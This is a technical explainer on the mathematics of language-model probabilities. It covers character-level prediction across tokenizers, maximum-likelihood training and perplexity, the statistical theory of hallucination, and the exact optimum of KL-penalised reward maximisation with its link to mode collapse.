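Sometimes we need the probability of the next character rather than the next token. The first step is to find the probability that a text starts with a given string s. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues add up the prefix probabilities of all token sequences that just cover s, meaning that the sequence reaches the end of s only with its last token, which may run past it. They call this set the covering. Each token adds at least one character, so the covering is finite. The probability of the next character c is then

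P(c | s) = P(text starts with sc) / P(text starts with s).

Under GPT-2, the covering of the string "Hello, worl" contains 36,608 token sequences. The one ending in "world" has 0.982 of the covering's total probability, and those ending in "worlds" and "worldwide" have 0.011 and 0.007. All three continue the string with "d", so the next character is "d" with probability above 0.99.

The usual procedure is to tokenise the prompt and have the model predict the next token. This fails here because the tokenizer splits the unfinished word "worl" into "wor" and "l", a split that never occurs at the start of "world" in the training data. GPT-2's most likely continuation is "worlwide". A common remedy, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a replacement that begins with the deleted characters. Here it deletes only the "l", so "wor" stays and the problem remains.

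Coverings can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues keep only the most probable sequences. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, keep only the canonical ones. With byte-pair encoding, the canonical cuts are already fixed everywhere except near the end of the prompt, so few sequences remain. Their method needed 0.72 extra tokens of computation on average for prompts of 100 characters, and its answers are exact apart from the probability on non-canonical sequences. They tested it on English documents cut off at random points, using OLMo 2 1B:

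| Method | Next character correct | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenise the prompt as it stands | 29.5% | 6.94 |
| Token healing | 71.6% | – |
| Covering with canonical sequences | 81.6% | 0.87 |

Predicting whole tokens from a proper token boundary, the same model scores 0.85 bits per character, so the conversion loses almost nothing.

Byte probabilities also give models with different tokenizers a common unit. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte distributions of three small models, and the combination beat the best of the three on five of seven tasks. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) uses byte probabilities for distillation. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) does too, but with a shortcut that groups the teacher's next-token probabilities by the tokens' bytes. This is exact for the first byte of a token but approximate for later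 bytes. In its example, "tiramisu", the tokens "is", "isu" and "isk" all fit after "tiram". Finding what follows "is" would require running the teacher again, so the program drops "is" and its probability of 0.125.

### When the difference matters

The difference between the probability of a text and that of one tokenisation mostly does not matter for training. The policy and the reference model normally share a tokeniser, and preference objectives compare their probabilities for the same token sequence, so π(y|x) can mean the probability of that sequence. However, the program must keep the tokens that the model sampled. If it decodes Yes|in|deed to text and tokenises it again, the log-probability rises from −4.02 to −1.82, although the text is the same.

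Log-probability per token is not a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, because a token of one model may cover more text than a token of the other. The usual solution is to divide the total log-probability by the number of characters or bytes. OLMo 2 1B has a loss of 2.67 nats per token at 4.518 characters per token, which is 2.67/(0.693 × 4.518) = 0.85 bits per character. Dividing by length does not remove the gap between canonical and summed scores, which differs between models. On speech transcripts, Chirkova and colleagues found a gap of 1.99% for GPT-2 and 0.23% for BLOOM, so a lead of one or two per cent could come from the scoring method. The gap may sometimes be much larger, as Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues measured 0.76 bits per byte for Llama 3.2 1B with canonical scoring and 0.635 with summing, a drop of 16%. This result is hard to reconcile with the other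 measurements, and until someone explains it, it is safest to estimate the gap for the models and texts being compared.

Correction is most clearly needed when a prompt ends inside a word. This is common in code completion, where users often stop partway through a name. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, a token can span several words, so even a prompt that ends with a complete word may end inside a token. Hayase and colleagues' correction raised Qwen3 1.7B's next-character accuracy on Chinese text from 32.8% to 52.7%. Chat prompts are largely unaffected because the template ends them with a special token, which no ordinary token can cross.

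## Fitting probabilities to data by maximum likelihood

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both look for the parameters θ that make the training text as probable as possible. The likelihood of a corpus is the product of the probabilities of its texts, so its logarithm is a sum over texts and, by the chain rule, over tokens:

log-likelihood(θ) = Σ_(x,y) log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

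In pretraining, the prompt x is empty and a document takes the place of the response. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative of this sum, usually divided by the number of tokens.

### Cross-entropy and the forward KL divergence

Fix a prompt, and let p(y) be the fraction of its responses in the data that equal y. The average loss per response is then the cross-entropy

−Σ_y p(y) log π_θ(y|x) = H(p) + KL(p‖π_θ).

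The entropy H(p) does not depend on θ, so minimising the loss is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence. (Reward maximisation leads to the reverse KL, with a target that the reward defines.)

Suppose the four-response example describes the data, so that 42% of responses are "Yes", 18% are "Yes indeed", 20% are "No" and 20% are "No indeed". A model that gives each response probability 0.25 has a loss of log 4 = 1.3863 nats. Training cannot reduce the loss below the entropy of the data, which is 1.3168 nats, but it can remove the remaining 0.0695. Of this, 0.0201 comes from the first word and 0.0494 from the choice after "Yes". The choice after "No" adds nothing because the model already gives each option the correct probability of 0.5.

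With a finite corpus, "the entropy of the data" can mean the entropy of the corpus's empirical distribution or the entropy of the process that produced the text. Almost every long passage occurs only once in a real corpus, so a model that memorised the corpus would have a training loss close to zero per token, but its loss on any new text would be infinite. Developers therefore also measure the loss on held-out text, where the lowest possible expected loss is the entropy of the process. Nobody knows this entropy exactly, but Shannon estimated it for English.

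### The gradient with respect to the logits

For one token position with logits z and observed token k, the loss is

ℓ = −log p_k = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_k.

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability pᵢ. So

∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the observed token, and pᵢ for every other token.

Take the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", and suppose that the text continues with "No". A gradient step of size 1 on the logits has this effect:

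| Token | Probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| No | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| Maybe | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

If the same context occurs many times, the average gradient with respect to a token's logit is the token's predicted probability minus its observed frequency, so it is zero when the two are equal. Multiplying these differences by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights gives the gradient for the weights. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) write out this step in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

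### Convex in the logits, not in the weights

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a function has no local minimum that is worse than its global one. The loss is convex in the logits because its second derivative in any direction v is

Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²,

which is the variance of v under the predicted probabilities and so never negative.

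The logits are a nonlinear function of the weights, so the loss, though convex in the logits, is generally not convex in the weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the correct token's logit exceeds its only rival's by ab. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−ab)), which is 0.018 at both a = b = 2 and a = b = −2, but 0.693 halfway between them, at a = b = 0. A convex function could not be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints.

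If training could set the logits for every context separately, gradient descent with small enough steps would bring the loss as close to its minimum as we like, and the model would match the data. Blondel and colleagues call this optimising in function space, and note that their results in this setting leave out optimisation and approximation error. A real network shares its weights across all contexts, so a step that helps in one context can hurt in another. Statements about "the optimum" of likelihood training therefore describe the model that would minimise the loss, and whether a given run reaches it is an empirical question. Blondel and colleagues' transformers came close to the known minimum, but they were tiny models with small vocabularies and short sequences.

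### True prefixes and supervised fine-tuning

Each term of the log-likelihood conditions on the tokens that precede y_t in the data, even if the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. Blondel and colleagues point out that it follows directly from applying likelihood to an autoregressive model, rather than being a separate training trick. It also lets a transformer process all positions of a known text in parallel.

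Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that training on true prefixes is short-sighted and leads to planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that this loss is minimized by the data distribution itself, whose first-token probabilities already account for everything that can follow. They think the difficulty is in reaching that minimum. Their reply defends the objective, but much of the practical complaint remains because, as they acknowledge, the network must learn to sum over all possible futures while seeing only the past, which may be hard.

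When the model generates text, it continues its own prefixes, some of which may be rare in the training data or absent from it. For example, if no response in the data begins with "No", the loss has no term for what comes after an initial "No", and the model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

The log-probability of a whole conversation is log π(x) + log π(y|x). Supervised fine-tuning masks the prompt, which drops the first term and leaves the same loss on the response tokens. (Preference-based methods can also maximise a likelihood, but it is the likelihood of people's choices between responses.)

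### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) log π(y|x)) = π(y|x)^(−1/T).

A model that always divides its probability equally among k possible next tokens has perplexity k. "Yes indeed" has probability 0.18 over three tokens, so its perplexity is 0.18^(−1/3) = 1.77. Leaving out the end token, which has probability 1 here, would raise the perplexity to 0.18^(−1/2) = 2.36, although the text's probability is the same. For a corpus, we add up the losses of all texts and divide by the total number of tokens. In the example, the average loss is 1.317 nats per text and the average length is 2.38 tokens, so the perplexity is exp(1.317/2.38) = 1.74.

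For comparisons across tokenizers, the usual measure is

bits per byte = −log₂ π(y|x) / number of bytes.

"Yes indeed" takes up ten bytes, counting the space, and −log₂ 0.18 is 2.47, so the result is 0.247 bits per byte.

### When a lower perplexity means a better model

Perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković and colleagues study a model that chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its average loss is

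−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

A model that is right 80% of the time with confidence 0.8 has a loss of 0.500. A model that is right 90% of the time with confidence 0.999 has a higher loss, 0.692, because the loss heavily penalizes confident errors. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, saving a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across these versions, so lower perplexity usually meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. This is one small task, chosen because transformers generalize poorly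 on it to longer inputs, but the result suggests that perplexity is reliable mainly on text that resembles the training data.

Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide an important error. One token with probability 0.001 in a text of 1,000 tokens adds only 0.007 nats to the average loss, even if that token is the answer to the question. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of transformers, a model that can copy arbitrarily long prefixes of some bit string with near certainty must copy some other long strings wrongly while its average loss stays close to zero. Changing one bit in a very long input barely changes the output, so the model writes the original string instead of the changed one, and the single wrong bit adds little to the average loss.

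Researchers also use perplexity to score generated text, with a second model supplying the probabilities. If q is the distribution of the generated text and m is the scoring model, the average loss is H(q) + KL(q‖m). H(q) is no longer fixed, and a generator can lower it by repeating itself. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives a handful of continuations scored by OLMo 2 13B. A repetitive one and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examined 2,750 stretches of generated speech and found that gibberish and readable speech had overlapping perplexities under all three scoring models, so no cutoff could separate them.

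### Calibration, coverage and copied errors

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days for which they forecast a 60% chance of rain. Cross-entropy favours calibration. If 60% of answers in the data open with "Yes", a model that predicts 0.9 instead of 0.6 has a cross-entropy 0.311 nats higher, as calculated earlier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

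The forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, so a model that cannot match the data exactly will spread its probability to cover all of it. Suppose half the responses in the data are "Yes" and half are "No indeed", but the model's probability of adding "indeed" cannot depend on the first word. The forward KL is then lowest when the model gives each of the four possible responses probability 0.25. The model covers both responses in the data, but half of what it generates ("Yes indeed" and "No") never occurs there.

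Broad coverage helps later training because that training can only reinforce good responses that the model sometimes produces. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that next-token prediction implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage can generalise faster than cross-entropy. Cross-entropy over whole sequences can grow with their length, so it is a poor predictor of success in later training.

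Likelihood has no term for truth either. If 30% of the texts that answer a question repeat a popular misconception, the best predictor will repeat it 30% of the time. According to Kalai and colleagues, models reproduce errors from their training data, and later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### From likelihood to hallucination

Kalai and colleagues argue that likelihood training would lead language models to produce plausible falsehoods, which they call hallucinations, even if every training text were true. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

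The argument starts from a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). The training distribution p assigns zero probability to errors. This premise is unrealistic, but it makes the conclusion stronger, since errors in the data should only raise the error rate.

The next premise is that the trained model p̂ is calibrated in a weak sense. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and let δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities on T by a factor s and renormalise. The loss changes by

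−p(T) log s + log(s p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)),

and the derivative of this at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T). If δ is not zero, a small rescaling lowers the loss, so training has not finished. Non-convexity does little harm to this step. It doesn't need the global minimum, only a network that can imitate the rescaling and training that has stopped finding such improvements. Nor does a small δ imply any knowledge, since a model that gives all texts equal probability has δ = 0.

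Kalai and colleagues then turn the model into a classifier that calls a text valid if it is in T. They test it on an even mixture of texts from p and errors picked uniformly at random. If the classifier is wrong with probability m, then

error rate of generated text ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the classifier accepts has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. The valid texts that the classifier rejects all lie outside T, and their total weight in the test is half of p's probability outside T. The model's probability outside T differs from p's by δ. Each valid text there has model probability at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability outside T, and the rest goes to errors.

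To check the bound on a single birthday, suppose the model gives each of 365 days probability 1/365. That is below 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and is wrong half the time. T is empty and δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364 = 0.99725, just below the true error rate of 364/365 = 0.99726.

The last premise is that training data leave some facts unlearnable. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know those it has seen. To estimate how many it has not seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's: the share of examples that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next example will be new. If 20% of birthday facts occur once in the data, they conclude, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem itself is a little weaker. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it gives, with probability at least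 99%,

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For a million examples this is about 0.08 − δ, and for a hundred million about 0.18 − δ. The theorem allows for training data with many "I don't know" answers, but these do not solve the problem, because a calibrated model must still give dates about as often as dates appear in the data.

Kalai and colleagues say this makes hallucination inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point. Such a program is badly calibrated in the sense used here, because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text. It can still be calibrated in the everyday sense that its stated confidence matches its actual confidence.

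However, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in the framework of Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the harm comes from putting any probability on statements outside the training data. They assume that at most K unseen statements are true and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each of the U unseen statements is then true with probability at most K/U, so if a model puts probability g on unseen statements, the expected probability it puts on false ones is at least g(1 − K/U). This result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce true sums it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic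 facts of that kind, or on facts that occur repeatedly.

Invented book and article references are harder to explain this way. Publications usually appear in many places, so few of them should occur only once, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in the final version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that poor models may be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of a poor model predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time on an even mix of sentences about women and men. This shows that the general bound covers more than rare facts, but it does not predict how often a modern model will invent a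 reference.

Kalai and colleagues blame the problem's persistence through later training on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so that a guess can only help the score. If an error loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for L = 3. They had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With this safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.52. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage abstention, though it doesn't measure how much those scores have shaped the training of any particular model. Maximum likelihood cannot include a penalty for errors,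 because it weights a wrong date and "I don't know" only by how often each occurs in the data, so a developer who wants to penalize errors more than abstentions has to score whole responses.

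## Maximising reward with a KL penalty: the exact solution

With a reward r(x, y) for whole responses, a developer can give a right date 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong date −3. The simplest objective is the expected reward, but if a single response has the highest reward, the policy that maximises this objective gives that response probability 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A more accurate reward would not prevent it, and they argue that we would not want a model that can produce only one response, even if that response is the best. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every distribution over them has the same expected reward, so maximising it does not favour keeping more than one.

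The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity. The connection with diversity is easier to see if we split the penalty in two, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does:

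−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x).

The entropy H(π) is higher when the policy spreads its probability widely, and the other term is higher when the policy puts more of its probability on responses that are likely under the reference.

### Deriving the optimum

Each prompt can have its own distribution over responses, so we can fix one prompt x and look for the best π. Writing out the KL divergence gives

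J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Divide both sides by β:

J(π)/β = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x, y)/β − log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Since r/β = log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π)/β = −Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

This looks like a negative KL divergence, except that the weights π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Their sum is the partition function,

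Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace the weights by Z(x) π*(y|x). The factor Z(x) comes out of the logarithm as a constant, because the probabilities π(y|x) sum to 1:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

By Gibbs' inequality, the last KL divergence is zero if π = π* and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore β log Z(x). Only π* reaches it, and every other policy falls short by β KL(π‖π*).

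Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this derivation and credit the result to earlier work. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for agents, where the distribution covers a whole sequence of states. It also notes that this is the basic argument behind variational inference, a standard method for approximating one distribution by another.

The objective contains KL(π‖π_ref), the divergence from the starting point, while the result contains KL(π‖π*), the divergence from the target. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as minimising a reverse KL divergence to a known target. This is still true if π is restricted to some family, such as the distributions a particular network can represent. The best member of the family is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), though it may not be close to π*.

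The result that π* itself is optimal depends on several conditions:

- π may be any distribution over responses. A real network has finitely many parameters and shares them across prompts.
- β is positive and Z(x) is finite. With infinitely many possible responses, an upper limit on the reward is enough to keep Z(x) finite.
- The reference gives every response some probability, as a softmax does. If π_ref(y|x) were zero, π*(y|x) would be zero too, whatever the reward.

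We cannot compute Z(x) for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible response. (DPO avoids the problem because Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.)

### The four-response example

Let β = 1, and let the reward be ln 2 = 0.693 for responses that contain "indeed" and 0 for the others. Since exp(ln 2) = 2, the weight of each response with "indeed" doubles:

| Response | Reference | exp(r/β) | Weight | π* |
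|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.304 |
| Yes indeed | 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.261 |
| No | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.145 |
| No indeed | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.290 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | Z = 1.38 | 1.000 |

The probability of "Yes" falls from 0.42 to 0.304 although its reward is zero, because other responses gained weight. The chance of "indeed" rises from 0.38 to 0.551, so the expected reward is 0.551 × 0.693 = 0.382. Subtracting the KL of 0.060 leaves 0.322, which is log 1.38. Other policies do worse:

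| Policy | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 0.382 | 0.060 | 0.322 | 0 |
| Reference | 0.263 | 0 | 0.263 | 0.059 |
| Reference restricted to "indeed" | 0.693 | 0.968 | −0.274 | 0.597 |
| Always "No indeed" | 0.693 | 1.609 | −0.916 | 1.238 |

The last two policies have the highest possible expected reward, but at β = 1 they score below the untrained reference.

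### The effect of β

A smaller β makes the same change in reward count for more:

| β | Yes | Yes indeed | No | No indeed | KL from reference | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.420 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.209 | 0.001 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.304 | 0.261 | 0.145 | 0.290 | 0.060 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.336 | 0.093 | 0.374 | 0.224 | 0.380 |
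| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.473 | 0.001 | 0.525 | 0.955 | 0.597 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.968 | 0.693 |

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and π* approaches the reference. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward, in the same proportions as under the reference. If β is exactly zero, those proportions no longer matter, and always responding "No indeed" is as good as any mixture of the two responses that contain "indeed".

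The target depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little until we know the scale of the rewards. Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt does not change π*, because the extra factor appears in both the weights and Z(x) and cancels.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues observe that π* has this form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

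A likelihood of this kind has to be a probability, so their proof requires rewards of zero or less. We can arrange this in the example by subtracting ln 2 from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. The likelihood is then 1 for responses with "indeed" and 1/2 for the others. To sample from π*, a program can draw a response from the reference, keep it if it contains "indeed", and otherwise toss a fair coin to decide whether to keep it. It keeps 0.38 + 0.62/2 = 0.69 of its draws, and "Yes indeed" makes up 0.18/0.69 = 0.261 of those. At β = 0.5 the likelihood for the others falls to 1/4, so the program keeps one only if two coin tosses both come up heads. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that the update is modest when the penalty is strong.

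At β = 1, the logarithm of the fraction kept is log 0.69 = −0.371, which equals the best value of the objective with the shifted rewards (0.322 − 0.693). Any other policy gives a lower value, so the objective is a lower bound on this logarithm. Statisticians call such a bound an evidence lower bound, and variational inference approximates a posterior by raising it.

Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to collapse, while an earlier method that minimises a forward KL divergence works about as well without being reinforcement learning. The dispute is partly about names, since the same formula fits both descriptions. Their more useful suggestion is to separate the choice of target from the method of approximating it. A model can turn out badly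 because π* was a poor target or because training did not get close to it, and these problems have different remedies.

The Bayesian reading does not help to choose β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave unexplained a finding by Bai and colleagues that, during training, expected reward is roughly linear in the square root of the KL from the reference. The formula for π* suggests a partial explanation. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then π* has an expected reward higher by σ²/β and a KL of σ²/(2β²), so

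gain in reward = σ √(2 KL).

The exact solution gives the optimum for each value of β, but a training run need not pass through those optima. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the KL reaches a chosen limit.

### Pass/fail rewards

When a program checks answers, the reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the reference passes with probability a, then Z = 1 − a + a exp(1/β), and π* passes with probability

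m = a exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a exp(1/β)).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends choosing the pass rate m and calculating β from it:

1/β = log(m/(1 − m)) + log((1 − a)/a).

For a target pass rate of 90%, a reference model that passes 10% of the time needs β = 0.23, and one that passes half the time needs β = 0.45. A reference that already passes 90% of the time needs an infinite β, which leaves it unchanged. The same β therefore gives very different pass rates with different reference models. To choose β, a developer must first estimate the reference's pass rate, a, from a batch of checked samples.

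As β approaches zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference conditioned on passing. Among all distributions that always pass, it is the closest to the reference, with a KL of −log a. That is 0.968 nats if the condition is to say "indeed" and only 13.8 nats if one response in a million passes. Korbak and colleagues describe the filtered model for a chatbot that must never swear: responses with curse words get probability zero, and the others keep their relative probabilities. (Their formula has the two cases the wrong way round.)

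The filtered model cannot be the target of a reverse KL divergence. Every softmax policy gives some probability to failing responses, which have zero probability under the filtered model, so KL(π‖filtered) is infinite for all such policies and cannot be used to compare them. The forward divergence, KL(filtered‖π), is finite or at least well defined, but estimating it requires samples from the filtered model.

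### Diversity of the target

Since Z(x) cancels in a ratio, we can compare any two responses exactly:

log[π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)] = log[π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) uses this formula to argue that the model that maximises the objective often produces only a narrow range of responses. If so, better optimisation would make the problem worse.

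The ratio of two responses' probabilities under π* grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two responses are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value in common use, the one with the higher reward is e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as probable under π*. A reward model's scores for two equally good poems can easily differ by that much. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because π* gives every response a positive probability, but a response with odds of one in 10⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

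If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was under the reference, whatever β is. In the four-response example, "Yes indeed" is always 0.9 times as probable as "No indeed". Lowering β therefore does not make a correct but unusual solution to a mathematics problem more probable relative to a common one that earns the same reward.

When two responses have different rewards, β determines whether π* favours the one that is more common under the reference model or the one that scores higher. They are equally probable under π* when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in reference log-probability. For "Yes" and "Yes indeed", this value is 0.693/0.847 = 0.82, so "Yes" is more probable at β = 1 and less probable at β = 0.5.

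GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by asking it for a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a model that produced only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

The target π* explains only part of this result. Because the rewards are equal, π* keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so it cannot explain the runs that ended on 2, and it explains those that ended on 1 only if the original model almost never produced 2. Another part of the explanation is probably that policies that always pass have nearly the same objective value. In the four-response example with β = 0.001, "always No indeed" scores only 0.001 × (1.609 − 0.968) = 0.0006 below the filtered model, a difference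 that random variation between samples can easily hide.

### Changing the reward to keep more answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a threshold for good responses and, among those above it, takes the one most probable under the reference as an anchor, z. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(x, z) + β [log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

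Multiplying π_ref(y|x) by the exponential of (this reward divided by β) gives π_ref(z|x) exp(r(x, z)/β), which is the same for every good response. In the four-response example at β = 1, the anchor is "No indeed". The reward for "Yes indeed" rises from 0.693 to 0.693 + log(0.20/0.18) = 0.799, and both responses get probability 0.282.

In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers about equally often and still used the correct format. Results on a creative writing task with Qwen3-1.7B were more mixed:

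| Method | Reward in training | Reward from a different model | Distinct ideas | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.166 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning method. MARA did better on the second reward model, which was not used in training. However, its gain in distinct ideas with reverse KL is within the margin of error, and semantic diversity did not return to its original level. In two drug discovery tasks, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the usual method at a lower threshold and 11–12% more at a higher one. Broader measures of molecular diversity stayed about the same.

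MARA's exact optimum would also make nearly every long response odd if the checker judged only the final answer. A correct solution can then be worded in an enormous number of ways, most of them odd, and the optimum would give each the same probability. Training probably stays well away from that optimum, because it only changes the rewards of responses that the model samples.

An entropy bonus is a gentler option. If we add η H(π) to the objective, the same derivation gives a target proportional to

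π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(x, y)/(β+η)).

With η = β, the solution uses the square roots of the reference probabilities, so odds of 15 to 1 between two correct answers shrink to about 4 to 1. The bonus also weakens the exponential effect of reward differences but does not remove it.

### Is the reverse KL to blame?

Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one cluster of probable outcomes, and the forward KL mass-covering. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, fell for models trained with a reverse KL penalty or with no KL penalty. It recommends a forward KL penalty instead.

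GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook description applies when the model is too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model matches the target under either divergence. Changing the penalty to β KL(π_ref‖π) changes the target itself, to

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x, y)),

where the constant Λ exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the four-response example at β = 1, Λ is 1.382 and the probability of "indeed" is 0.551, almost the same as before. This target also keeps the reference's ratio between responses with equal rewards. However, reward gaps no longer have an exponential effect, so the direction of the penalty can still matter when β is small.

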